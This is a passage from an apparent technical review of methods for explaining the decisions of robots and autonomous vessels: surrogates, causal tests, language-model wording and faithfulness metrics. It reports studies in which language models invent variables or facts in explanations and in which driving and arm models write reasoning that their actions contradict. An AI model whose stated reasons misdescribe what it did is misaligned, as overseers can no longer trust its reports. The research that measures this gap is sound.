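A planner can also meet the operator's demand by adding an action that serves no purpose. When the question was why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the new plan had Tom prepare the shelf but never used it, and took 23.0 minutes in total. When the action also had to contribute to the goal, the plan took 29.0 minutes. An operator who saw only the first figure would underestimate how long a plan that uses shelf 4 takes.

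Comparing feasibility is harder than comparing cost. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 altered problems from standard planning tests, and the planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, usually three minutes. Those 86 may still have solutions. A display should therefore show "no plan found in three minutes", and use "impossible" only when the planner has proved that no plan exists.

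The original plan may not be the best one. Some of the forced alternatives in this test were better, and one cut the plan's duration from 256 to 171 units. These improvements came from random questions, so an experienced operator who asks "why not?" may well expose a poor plan.

In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) instead look for the smallest change to the planning problem that would allow the plan the operator wanted. This works even when there is no plan to compare. In one of their examples, a delivery driver is at a coffee shop, the truck is at a depot, and there is no way to walk between them. The explanation is that the deliveries would have been possible if the driver had started at the depot.

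The user has to specify which changes are permissible. In another example, the truck must go from the coffee shop to a butchery, but no road connects them, so the solution is to relax the conditions for driving. That might reveal a mistake in the planning problem, but it doesn't help a dispatcher, because real trucks need roads. Gigante and colleagues prove that finding such changes is often about as computationally hard as finding a plan. They do not test a working system.

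### Why a log cannot establish a cause

A log cannot show which of two conditions caused a behaviour if the two always occur together, as with the false rule about the low battery. If the vessel always launches at noon and its battery runs low around dusk, a surrogate might learn the rule "return when it is dark", even if the vessel's software ignores light. A search on the surrogate would then produce the explanation "in daylight, the vessel would have carried on".

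In the log, the probability of a return given darkness, $P(\text{return} \mid \text{dark})$, is high. To explain the return, we need the probability of a return if someone makes it dark and changes nothing else, written $P(\text{return} \mid do(\text{dark}))$. This intervention breaks the link between darkness and the time since launch, so any remaining effect must come from the darkness itself. In a simulator, an analyst can switch off the sun while the battery is full, and if the vessel carries on, darkness alone was not the cause.

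Intervening in a simulator also reveals indirect effects that a test query misses. If the vessel's decision rule ignores wind, changing only the wind reading does not change its decision, but an hour of strong simulated wind drains the battery and sends the vessel home early.

According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), association can answer "what happened?" and interventions can answer "how?" and "what if?", but answering "why?" also requires undoing a past event and working out what would have followed. For the vessel, this means simulating that particular afternoon rather than an average one, using the recorded wind, current and traffic and changing only the battery.

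### Building a causal model of the robot

A causal model lets a program work out the consequences of a change without simulating the whole scene each time. Engineers can derive much of this model from a behaviour tree. In a sequence, for example, each step runs only if the one before it succeeded, so the success of one step is a cause of the next one running.

The method in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* combines these links with a state model, in which engineers describe how values such as a user's attention and engagement affect each other. The robot also records every change in its state. When someone asks "why A and not B?", the program restores the recorded situation, changes one possible cause at a time and calculates whether B would have followed. If no single change is enough, it tries pairs, then larger combinations. In one example, a robot that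 runs memory exercises ended a session because the user's frustration was 0.8. At 0.7 or below, it would have repeated the exercise. Someone can then ask why the frustration was so high, and the program can trace the answer back to earlier events.

To test the method, the researchers ran a behaviour tree twice, changed one starting value in the second run, and asked the program to explain the first difference in behaviour. In randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 changes affected behaviour, and the program's answers included the altered value every time. It also succeeded in all 196 relevant runs of a simulated memory exercise with a 33-node tree, taking about half a second on average. Two small open language models, given the same information, found the altered value in at most 53% of runs. Those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

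The perfect score partly reflects an easy test. The program passed if the altered value appeared anywhere in its list of explanations, and for the memory exercise that list averaged about ten entries and once reached 37. The state model also matched the rules of the simulation, so the test shows that the search works when the causal model is correct. Engineers modelling a real robot may leave out a causal link, and the program cannot find causes that depend on it. The method also assumes that the same state always leads to the same result, which noisy sensors and slipping wheels would violate.

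Without access to the software, a team can try to learn the causal model. Marfil and colleagues describe a method by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro that learns a causal network from simulated tasks and applies it to real robots. It explains a failure by comparing it with the nearest state in which the task would have succeeded. The method can answer questions such as why a robot dropped a cube, but not why it chose to pick up that cube.

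### How much each method has to know

| Method | What it needs from the robot or its supplier | What can make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search on a surrogate | A log | The surrogate changes its prediction at the wrong point |
| Search on a surrogate, checked against the controller | Test queries, and the physical links between state values | An unlisted link lets through an impossible state |
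| Replay in a simulator | The policy in a form that runs there, and the recorded conditions | The simulated world differs from the real one |
| Forcing an alternative into a plan | The planning problem and a planner to run | The problem leaves out something that matters on site |
| Causal model from a behaviour tree | The tree, the inputs and outputs of its steps, and a state model | A missing link, or chance in the robot's behaviour |

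Contrastive planning may be the easiest of these for a warehouse operator to obtain. If the operator's own fleet software assigns the jobs, the operator may already have the planning problem and can ask "why not?" without involving the robots' manufacturers. The wind-farm company depends more on its vessel's manufacturer, because the vessel decides on board when to turn back.

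## Putting the explanation into words

A path through a decision tree, a list of attribution scores or an altered battery level is of little use to an operator until software turns it into a sentence. The software can fill in a fixed template or pass the data to a language model to write the sentence. The choice affects accuracy as well as style, because a language model can add details that are not in the data.

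### One decision written both ways

Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, trained language models to explain the missions of simulated marine vehicles. In one of their examples, a vessel called Alpha is heading back to where it started. These are the values that the language model received:

| Value | Setting |
|---|---|
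| Name | Alpha |
| Deploy | True |
| Return | True |
| Next point | Starting point |
| Direction of next point | Northwest |
| Heading | Northwest |
| Obstacle | Obstacle A |
| Distance to obstacle | Very far |

A simple template for this situation might be "[name] is returning to its [next point] because its return state is active". Filled in, it becomes "Alpha is returning to its starting point because its return state is active", which is true but gives the operator very little information.

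The language model's version begins "After visiting all survey waypoints, Alpha is returning back to its starting point". It adds that the vessel is going back for recovery and that Obstacle A is too far away to affect the route. This is much closer to what a colleague would say, but the opening clause goes beyond the data. According to the same system's answer to a follow-up question, the return state becomes active either when the vessel has visited every waypoint or when the control station orders it home. None of the eight values shows which applied. If someone had called Alpha back halfway through the survey, the table could look the same and the explanation would be false.

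A programmer writing a template would also find this gap, but before the mission. To print "after visiting all survey waypoints", the template needs a value that records whether the vessel has visited them all, so the programmer would have to add one to the log.

### Templates compared with language models

A template cannot add made-up facts, but it will repeat any error in the data it receives. Better wording would not have corrected the surrogate's false prediction on the Charles River, for example. Templates also cover only situations that someone has prepared for. *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, 2020) does this preparation by defining types of failure that a robot can report.

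Preparing templates is manageable for a small set of decisions. A surrogate tree with 15 leaves needs about 15 sentences for its "why" answers, and a supplier can read all of them before the vessel leaves harbour. Covering "why this and not that?" for six behaviours adds 30 combinations. Gavriilidis and colleagues consider templates slow to develop and poorly suited to complex or changing missions.

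A third option lies between a template and a free hand. Another program works out the reason, and the language model only words it.

| | Fixed template | Language model wording a computed reason | Language model reading raw logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Adds nothing, but repeats errors in its data | May add or drop facts | Has to find the reason as well, and may invent one |
| Flexibility | Answers only prepared questions | Adapts its wording and can take follow-up questions | Accepts any question |
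| Delay | Negligible | Usually a second or more | Several seconds or more |
| Audit | Someone can read every template in advance | Someone can compare each text with the reason behind it | Someone has to go back to the logs |

How long a language model takes to produce an explanation depends on the model and the hardware. In the memory-exercise test in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, the two language models averaged between 2 and 24 seconds per explanation, at least four times as long as the causal search. With the simpler of two prompts, the smaller model, phi4, cited a nonexistent variable in 188 of 190 explanations. Some of the invented names were close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others matched nothing the robot recorded.

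Training a language model on examples improves its wording more easily than its accuracy. Gavriilidis and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions and explanations for 8,051 recorded situations, then trained three small open models on them. For Mistral, the best of the three, training raised the score for overlap with the wording of the GPT-3.5 examples from 0.37 to 0.65, but the factual scores stayed at 0.98 for accuracy and 0.88 for precision. The factual scores measure whether the objects, places, speeds and behaviours in the text match the data, not how the text connects them, so a nonsensical explanation such as "Alpha is returning because Obstacle A is very far away" would score well.

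The team also asked 21 people from the robotics industry and universities to choose between explanations in three scenarios. They preferred a template 70% of the time and the language model's text 15% of the time, and otherwise chose all the explanations or none. These figures overstate the preference for templates, because each scenario offered two templates and only one text from the model, so picking one at random would have favored a template two-thirds of the time.

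Other comparisons gave different results. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* cites a user study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people found a language model's explanations of robot failures less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), people who read explanations from a text-generating model were as good at identifying a simulated robot's failures and their solutions as people who read hand-scripted explanations. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

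### Giving a language model the decision path

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues use a surrogate tree to keep the language model close to the agent's behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's policy, using DAgger.
2. For the state in question, follow the tree to a leaf and write each condition on the path as a plain statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
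3. Put these statements and the agent's action into a prompt, along with a description of the environment, an account of what the statements mean and three worked examples by a human expert.
4. Have the language model write the reason.

The prompt includes a warning that the agent may not be acting sensibly, because language models tend to justify what an agent ought to do instead of explaining what it did. The prompt also has to correct the model's assumptions about the environment, such as GPT-4's assumption that rubble blocks movement, which was false in this simulation. Anyone applying the method to a warehouse would have to find and correct such assumptions for that environment too.

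The system writes an explanation only when the tree's action matches the agent's. In a simulated search and rescue mission, the trees matched 83% to 100% of the agents' actions. In a simple navigation game they matched only 75%, so about a quarter of the agent's moves there would go unexplained.

The search and rescue mission takes place in 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the true strategy in every case. Under the search policy, the agents explore all the rooms before doing anything else. Under the rescue policy, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them.

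The hardest test used ambiguous states, in which both policies lead to the same move now but different moves next. For 20 examples of each combination, a human expert judged whether GPT-4's explanation identified the right strategy.

| Agent's policy | GPT-4 received the decision path | GPT-4 received examples of past states and actions | GPT-4 received only the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
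| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to explain ambiguous moves as attempts to rescue someone. This was often right when the agents followed the rescue policy and never right when they were searching. Under a third policy, the agents followed a fixed route and ignored the victims. GPT-4 was then 80% accurate when given the path, 5% when given past examples and 0% when given only the current state. An operator would get a similar result from a language model that explained every turn of a survey vessel as avoiding an obstacle, because that is a sensible reason for a vessel to turn.

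A better language model could not solve the whole problem. In an ambiguous case, even a perfect model would have to guess the strategy if it had only the current state. Past examples contain some evidence of the strategy, and newer models may use it better than GPT-4 did. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same figures for ambiguous states, so the results are older than their 2025 publication suggests.

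The path did worse on details. In the ambiguous search cases, the explanations identified the right strategy 90% of the time but the room the agent was heading for only 35% of the time. GPT-4 also used each explanation to predict the agent's next action. When an agent under the rescue policy was about to complete a short-term goal, such as clearing the rubble in front of it, these predictions were right 40% of the time with the path, 65% with the current state alone, and 75% with past examples. The path contains only the conditions behind the present action, so it gives little information about what the agent will do next. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current state to the prompt.

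The same limit applies to follow-up questions. The 2023 version of the system lets users ask what the agent would have done if some feature had been different. But changing a condition on the path leads to another branch of the tree, which the language model's prompt does not include, so its answer is a guess. Running the altered state through the tree would at least give the surrogate's answer.

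### Explanations that help people and still contain inventions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, most of them university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and then predicted again. GPT-4 wrote some of the explanations, given either the decision path or past examples. A human expert wrote others, and some were templates that listed the conditions on the path.

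The path-based explanations led to significantly more correct predictions than no explanation, the templates or the explanations based on past examples. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher, depending on the comparison, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison. The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's, but in a study of this size that does not show they are equally good.

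Participants' preferences followed a different pattern. They liked the expert's explanations better than the path-based ones, and the path-based ones better than the templates. They had no clear preference between the path-based explanations and the past examples, even though the past examples had helped them less. In interviews, some recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it equal or better because they thought it could be true of some other agent. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way for a buyer to find false explanations.

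Zhang and colleagues used "template" for a very different kind of text than Gavriilidis and colleagues did, which may explain why templates scored low in one study and were preferred in the other. Zhang and colleagues' example of a path has 32 statements, most of them about where the engineer is not and which rooms contain no rubble. Gavriilidis and colleagues' marine templates were short texts by experts who had already chosen what mattered. An expert can make that choice in advance for a few behaviours, but a deep tree has so many paths that a language model has to make it each time.

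Some of the explanations contained invented facts, and participants did not reliably notice them, even though a tutorial had warned them about errors and they had been asked to mark any they saw. They were somewhat more likely to mark an error when there was one (odds ratio 1.62), but the difference was far from statistically significant. The reported standard error gives a 95% range from about 0.3 to 10, so the study is too small to show that people cannot detect invented facts. It does give buyers good reason not to rely on operators alone to catch errors.

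The invented facts also had no measurable effect on how well people predicted the robot's next move. That is reassuring for someone working beside the robot who only needs to know where it is going next, but a maintenance engineer also needs to know the true cause.

### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

GPT-4 invented fewer facts when it had the decision path than when it had past examples or only the current state. It sometimes invented more with past examples than with the current state alone, so extra data can make a language model less reliable. Love and colleagues found the same on a physical robot with HEXAR, which sends each question to a single specialised explainer.

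| Part of the robot | How its explainer works | What it needs from that part |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step | The plan and its errors |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered log messages, with a list of example problems | Detailed logs from the navigation software |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds what would have changed the outcome, and a language model improves the wording | The structure of the program |
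| Speech | A template reports that the robot ran out of time to speak | A timeout signal |
| Pizza recommender | LIME finds the ingredient that influenced the choice most | Answers to test queries |

To choose an explainer, HEXAR first checks the latest plan. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, it automatically picks the explainer for that part. Otherwise, it uses a language model to choose an explainer based on the wording of the question.

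The researchers staged the 20 test situations, for example by placing obstacles in the robot's way, shortening a time limit or giving it a faulty plan. They recorded each situation with three versions of the task, which made 60 recordings. Each method then answered three questions about every recording, producing 180 explanations. An explanation counted as accurate if it included the true cause and nothing false.

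HEXAR's explanations were accurate 93% of the time. A single language model that read all the logs and other data at once reached 66%. A version that merged the answers of all five explainers reached 67%, mainly because the planner's explainer kept reporting faults in plans that were fine. HEXAR was also faster, averaging 1.7 seconds, compared with 7.9 for the single model and 10.1 for the merged version.

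All three methods used phi4, the small model that cited non-existent variables in nearly every explanation of the memory exercise. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but within the HEXAR test, the gap between 66% and 93% came from how the researchers divided the work. The single model did about as well as HEXAR on most parts of the robot but fell behind on asking a person for help, the skill that had a causal model. A buyer could therefore start with one language model and add specialized explainers only for the parts it explains badly.

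The 93% figure calls for some caution, partly because co-authors labelled the explanations. The 180 cases came from only 20 situations, so they are far from independent, and many depended on faults the researchers had chosen. They also wrote the navigation explainer's list of example problems, and a factory robot will eventually have a problem that no such list includes. The researchers did not run a user study, so although the result shows that the explanations were correct, it does not show that they helped anyone.

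HEXAR is only partly model-agnostic. Building the causal model requires knowing how the help-seeking program works, and the navigation explainer relies on logs that many manufacturers would not share. Someone who can see only a robot's position and job status could not build either.

### Writing explanations from logs and sensor data

HEXAR's single-model baseline resembles a system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues (2024), which collects all of a robot's logs and has a language model answer questions about them. Love and colleagues note that the system is presented as suitable for any robot running ROS 2 (a common set of open-source robot software) but was validated only in a navigation scenario.

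According to the same account, other systems summarise the data before asking for an explanation:

- REFLECT combines the robot's plan, sound recordings and a description of the scene from a depth camera. It then checks whether the robot achieved each step. If a step failed, it asks the language model what went wrong in carrying out the plan, and otherwise it looks for a fault in the plan itself.
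- RONAR uses the plan, the scene, and the positions of the robot's base and joints to write a running account of events, which can later support an explanation of a failure.
- RACCOON chooses the relevant parts of the robot first, like HEXAR, but a single language model then explains all of them.

REFLECT's separate check is useful because a log may record only that the robot sent the command "close gripper", while a camera can show that the cup is still on the table. An integrator could install such a camera without the manufacturer's help. However, a summary that misses the cup will mislead the language model just as a bad log would.

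How much a log reveals depends on what the developers chose to write in it. A navigation log may contain the message "no valid path found", which is already most of an explanation, so the language model only has to find and rephrase it. The model has no such message to work from if the log only lists positions. Buyers who compare log-based explanation tools should test them on their own robots' logs, since the tools will probably perform better in demonstrations that use detailed research logs.

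Scheltinga notes in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that language models often fail to explain even detailed logs consistently well. Scheltinga tries to improve the explanations by retraining a small share of the models' parameters.

A more controlled approach retrieves the relevant facts from a structured knowledge base and uses the language model only for the wording. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) does this for an inspection carried out by a person and a robot. One explanation was still very hard to read at 941 words, although the version without the language model was even longer. The researchers advise users to read through the explanations for their own application and adjust the prompts.

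An operator on the move cannot wait for a long text, so some systems limit the length of explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, limits the language model to 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 words, and delivers the text as the model produces it. The study compares explanations based on obstacles alone with others that also use the planned route and a longer history of what the robot has seen. The researchers expected the additional data to make the explanations clearer and more trustworthy. Given the HEXAR results, it is worth checking whether the additional data also leads to more false statements.

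### When the robot writes its own reasons

Some vision-language-action models generate written reasoning before the robot moves. A robot arm might produce the text "Now I need to pick up the soup" and then reach for the can. The text is another output of the network, and the movement may not depend on it. To a buyer it still looks like the ideal explanation, because it comes from the robot itself and needs no surrogate model.

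A robot's written plan sometimes visibly differs from what it does. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arm whose written plan was to pick up the soup but which grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. The paper's solution is to generate several possible movements, simulate the result of each and carry out the one that best matches the plan. This improved success on familiar tasks by 8%.

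Driving models have the same problem. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist and then planned to speed up. A leading open model, Alpamayo 1.5, responded appropriately to the hazard in its reasoning in 17% of cases and in its planned path in 15%, but the two matched in under 5%. A model that Foutter and colleagues trained to keep its reasoning and actions consistent reached only 7.6%. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, so these figures are a better guide to how the models rank than to how they would perform on real roads.

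Even an explanation that is consistent with the action can be false. Suppose a vessel outputs "the battery is low, so I am returning" and then returns. Its network may have reacted to the fading light, and the sentence about the battery may have had no effect on the movement. Foutter and colleagues state formally that consistent text is necessary, but not sufficient, for the reasoning to have caused the action.

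A real test has to change the reasoning and leave everything else alone. If $o$ is what the robot observes, $z$ its written reasoning and $a$ its action, the question is whether

$$P(a \mid do(z = z'), o)$$

shifts to match the new reasoning $z'$ when $o$ stays the same. If someone replaces "keep to this lane" with "turn right" and the car still goes straight on, the text was not driving it.

In at least one model, the written reasoning influences the movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated robot arm instructions that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with the text it would have written for the correct instruction. This raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, although the rate remained 38 points lower than with a correct instruction. The text therefore partly caused the arm's behaviour. The study used tasks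 that the robot could identify only from language, so the effect may be smaller where the camera image makes the task obvious.

Some suppliers will probably offer this kind of text as the "reasons for decisions" that investigators need at level 4 of the draft IEEE 7001 standard. The recorder should store it, because the robot produced it at the time and it may have influenced what the robot did. But buyers should call it the robot's stated reasoning in the contract, and require the supplier to show that changing the text changes the action for that model and that kind of task.

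## Checking the explanation against the robot

A buyer has to test an explanation against the robot, because nobody can tell whether it is true just by reading it. The tester can sensibly start with the easiest test, which compares the surrogate's decisions with the robot's. Because an explanation can pass any one test and fail the next, the tester can then change the inputs that the explanation names, repeat the explanation for slightly different states, and finally let the surrogate drive the robot in a simulator.

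### Agreement for each action

Suppose an integrator fits a surrogate to a factory cart's log and tests it on 1,000 decisions held back from training. Most are routine, such as driving on or turning, but 20 are emergency stops.

| Decisions | Number | Surrogate's errors | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 980 | 12 | 98.8% |
| Emergency stops | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

The surrogate's overall fidelity of 98% does not show that it explains stops correctly, because a surrogate that never predicted a stop and got every routine decision right would score the same. The vessel study's 99% in its river trial was also an overall figure. Operators mostly ask about the stops, and in two out of five of those the cart's surrogate would be explaining something the cart did not do.

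The tester should also count how often the surrogate predicts a stop that doesn't happen. If all 12 of the routine errors were of this kind, the surrogate predicted 24 stops and only half of them happened. An operator who asked "Would the cart stop here?" and was told "yes" could not rely on that answer.

Twenty stops are also too few for a precise figure. If the surrogate is right on 12 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. Staging extra stops in a test hall or a simulator is much faster than waiting for them to occur.

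A buyer who wants a single figure can give costly errors more weight, much as VIPER does when it selects training records. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines how critical a moment is by the reward a robot would lose if something disturbed its policy there:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward from time $t$ onwards, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with its actions disturbed for $n$ steps. Measuring this requires a simulator and a definition of reward. An integrator with neither could set the weights by judgement. If one wrong stop counts as much as 50 wrong routine decisions, the cart's weighted fidelity is 79%. That figure depends heavily on the choice of 50, so the fidelity for stops should appear beside it.

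### Changing the inputs that the explanation names

A surrogate can match every recorded decision even when the explanation drawn from it is false, as the low-battery rule was. To catch this, the tester has to change the input named in the explanation on the robot itself and check whether the robot's decision changes as predicted. Changing the input on the surrogate would only show whether the explanation fits the surrogate.

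Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several ways of scoring such tests. Let $s(x)$ be the robot's score for the action it chose, such as its probability of stopping. Three of the measures are:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in $s$ when the tester removes the named inputs. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour.
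- **Sufficiency** is the fall in $s$ when the tester keeps the named inputs and removes everything else. Here a small fall is good.
- **Infidelity** is the average squared gap between the change that the attribution scores predict and the change that occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores and $I$ is a random change to the inputs. If the scores imply that removing a laser reading lowers the probability of a stop by 0.30, and it really falls by 0.05, the squared gap for that change is 0.0625.

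Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In an invented example of this, a cart is moving fast, and both its camera and laser scanner have detected a person.

| Inputs left in place | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Camera, laser and speed | 0.95 |
| Camera only | 0.60 |
| Speed only | 0.30 |
| Laser and speed | 0.90 |
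| Camera and laser | 0.65 |

The explanation that the camera detected a person has a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The explanation that the cart was moving fast has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.30. The camera explanation scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the speed explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Removing the camera makes little difference because the laser also detected the person.

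Shanklin and colleagues argue that testers must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. An operator who wants to know whether the cart had enough reason to stop should look at sufficiency. An engineer trying to prevent needless stops should look at comprehensiveness, because it shows what removing a cause would achieve. If the purpose is unclear, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree, because the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

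A buyer who cannot send test queries can still change some inputs physically, for example by unplugging the robot when its battery is low or covering its camera in a closed-off area.

Even a faithful explanation describes only the robot. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not together show how the world works. Suppose a monitoring program predicts bearing failures mainly from motor temperature. A faithful explanation will identify temperature as the main factor in the prediction, but it does not show that heat damages the bearings, so a maintenance engineer who installs extra cooling might not prevent any failures.

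### Stability under small changes

If a cart stops twice in almost the same situation, the two explanations should be almost the same. One way to test this is to add a little noise to the state, explain each noisy copy and find the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the state:

$$L = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

*VARSHAP* (2025), a study of attribution methods, used ten copies of each case with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. A related measure, max-sensitivity, measures only the change in the explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses it to test stability, alongside infidelity to test faithfulness. On a robot, the noise should match the error of the real sensors. If a laser scanner is accurate to two centimetres, the explanation should not depend on a one-centimetre difference.

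An explanation should change when the robot's action changes. For example, a cart that stops for anything within a metre drives on when an obstacle is 1.01 metres away and stops when it is 0.99 metres away. The tester should therefore compare explanations only across the noisy copies in which the robot does the same thing.

A method can also easily be stable without being right, as a program that always answers "obstacle ahead" would be. Schuster and Boge argue that a method must be stable before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence. They also point out that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. With robots, engineers can partly get around this by staging an event whose cause they know.

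### Letting the surrogate drive

Tests of single decisions miss errors that build up as a robot moves. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes control problems in which the path error of a copied controller is exponentially larger than its error in the states that the original controller visits. Whether this happens depends on how sensitive the system is to small disturbances. An error of one millimetre disappears in a system that damps errors, but if it grows by 10% at each step, it reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

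Yin, Lam and Watson measured the difference between matching commands and matching paths with their explainable control framework. Its surrogate is a set of fuzzy rules, such as "IF the angular velocity is negative AND the angle is neutral, THEN the force is...", followed by a linear formula. A condition in a fuzzy rule can be partly true, and the degree to which a value $x$ belongs to a category centred on $c$ is

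$$\mu(x) = e^{-(x-c)^2}$$

A rule's strength is the product of the degrees of its conditions. The surrogate's output is the average of the rules' formulas, weighted by their strengths. For example, if two rules have one condition each, centred on 0 and 1, their shares of the total strength at $x = 0.25$ are 0.62 and 0.38. If their formulas give forces of 10 and 20, the output is 13.8. The framework also averages the coefficients in the formulas to give each state value an attribution score.

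Yin and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated pole that a moving cart keeps upright. They chose 50 starting states and trained a surrogate for each in three steps:

1. Fit the rules to the controller's commands near the starting state, for up to 2,000 rounds of training.
2. Continue for up to 500 rounds on a mixture of nearby states and states from the whole range.
3. Spend up to 50 rounds reducing the difference between the controller's and the surrogate's paths from the starting state, while keeping the commands close as well.

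They compared these surrogates with one fitted to the whole range of states and with others that each merged ten local rule sets into one for a region.

| Surrogate | Average error in single commands | Average error in the path of the angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Local, after step 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Local, after step 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Local, after step 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |
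| Merged rules for a region | 1.6 | 0.0007 |

After step 1, the error in single commands was about 20 times smaller than for the whole-range surrogate, but the path was slightly less accurate. The pole moves away from its starting state as it settles, and the local rules are inaccurate for the states it reaches next. Step 2 made the commands near the start less accurate but cut the path error by 86%. A supplier who measured only single commands would have kept the step 1 surrogate and rejected the step 2 surrogate, even though it followed the real path much more closely.

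The pendulum is an easy test in other respects too. Even the worst average path error is only about 1.4 degrees, for poles that start up to 40 degrees from upright, so every surrogate imitated the controller fairly well. The controller was itself fuzzy, so the surrogate had a suitable form from the start. Step 3 also needs equations for how the system moves. These are simple for a pole on a cart, but a vessel in wind and current would need a simulator checked against the real vessel.

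### The Turtlebot comparison

The same team then explained a neural network that steers a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, past three obstacles to a target. The network receives 14 values, but the team described each situation with five to make the explanations readable: the distance and angle to the target, the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. They explained how sharply the robot turns, measured as the difference between the speed commands for its two wheels.

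The study produced 100 local explanations on each of four maps and compared the fuzzy rules with three methods for local explanations, LIME, SHAP and MAPLE. The table gives the range of the four map averages.

| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Surrogate fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.61–0.67 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.74–0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.54–0.59 | 0.59–0.60 | – |
| LIME | 0.45–0.52 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.24–0.29 |
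| MAPLE | 0.37–0.44 | 0.58–0.61 | – |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the features' scores and their estimated effects on the output, so 1 would be perfect. Surrogate fit is the share of the variation in turning that the surrogate reproduces. LIME's linear model reproduced only about a quarter of it, so its scores describe a controller that behaves differently from the real one. The fuzzy rules reproduced between three quarters and four fifths.

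The fuzzy rules' lead over SHAP is less certain. On the third map, the fuzzy rules averaged 0.61 and SHAP 0.59, a gap that could easily be due to chance given how much the scores varied between explanations. On the fourth map, the gap was more convincing, at 0.66 to 0.54. All the methods scored about 0.6 on monotonicity, which measures how often the ranking of the features matches the order of their effects. A random ranking would average 0.5.

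These scores also leave out a good deal:

- The team did not calculate faithfulness from the controller's own answers to altered features. They estimated its outputs by kernel regression, which averages the outputs of similar cases. The scores therefore show how well the explanations match a smoothed stand-in.
- The measure of turning is the same for left and right, so the explanations cannot answer "Why did it go left?"
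- Yin and colleagues report no test in which the surrogate drives the Turtlebot, although the pendulum results show why one is needed.
- The engineer who uses the explanations in the paper is imaginary.

In one scenario, this imaginary engineer wonders why the robot turned sharply away from its target. While the robot was passing an obstacle, the angles to the obstacle and the target had the highest scores, at 0.074 and 0.071. Afterwards, the score for the obstacle's angle fell to 0.001 and the distance to the target became most important. These scores give a plausible and useful account of a robot that avoids a collision and then heads for its goal.

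The paper also concludes from the rules that the robot consistently turns harder the closer the obstacle is to straight ahead. The rules themselves give these turning strengths:

| | Obstacle at a small angle | Obstacle at a medium angle | Obstacle at a large angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at a small angle | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Target at a medium angle | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Target at a large angle | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

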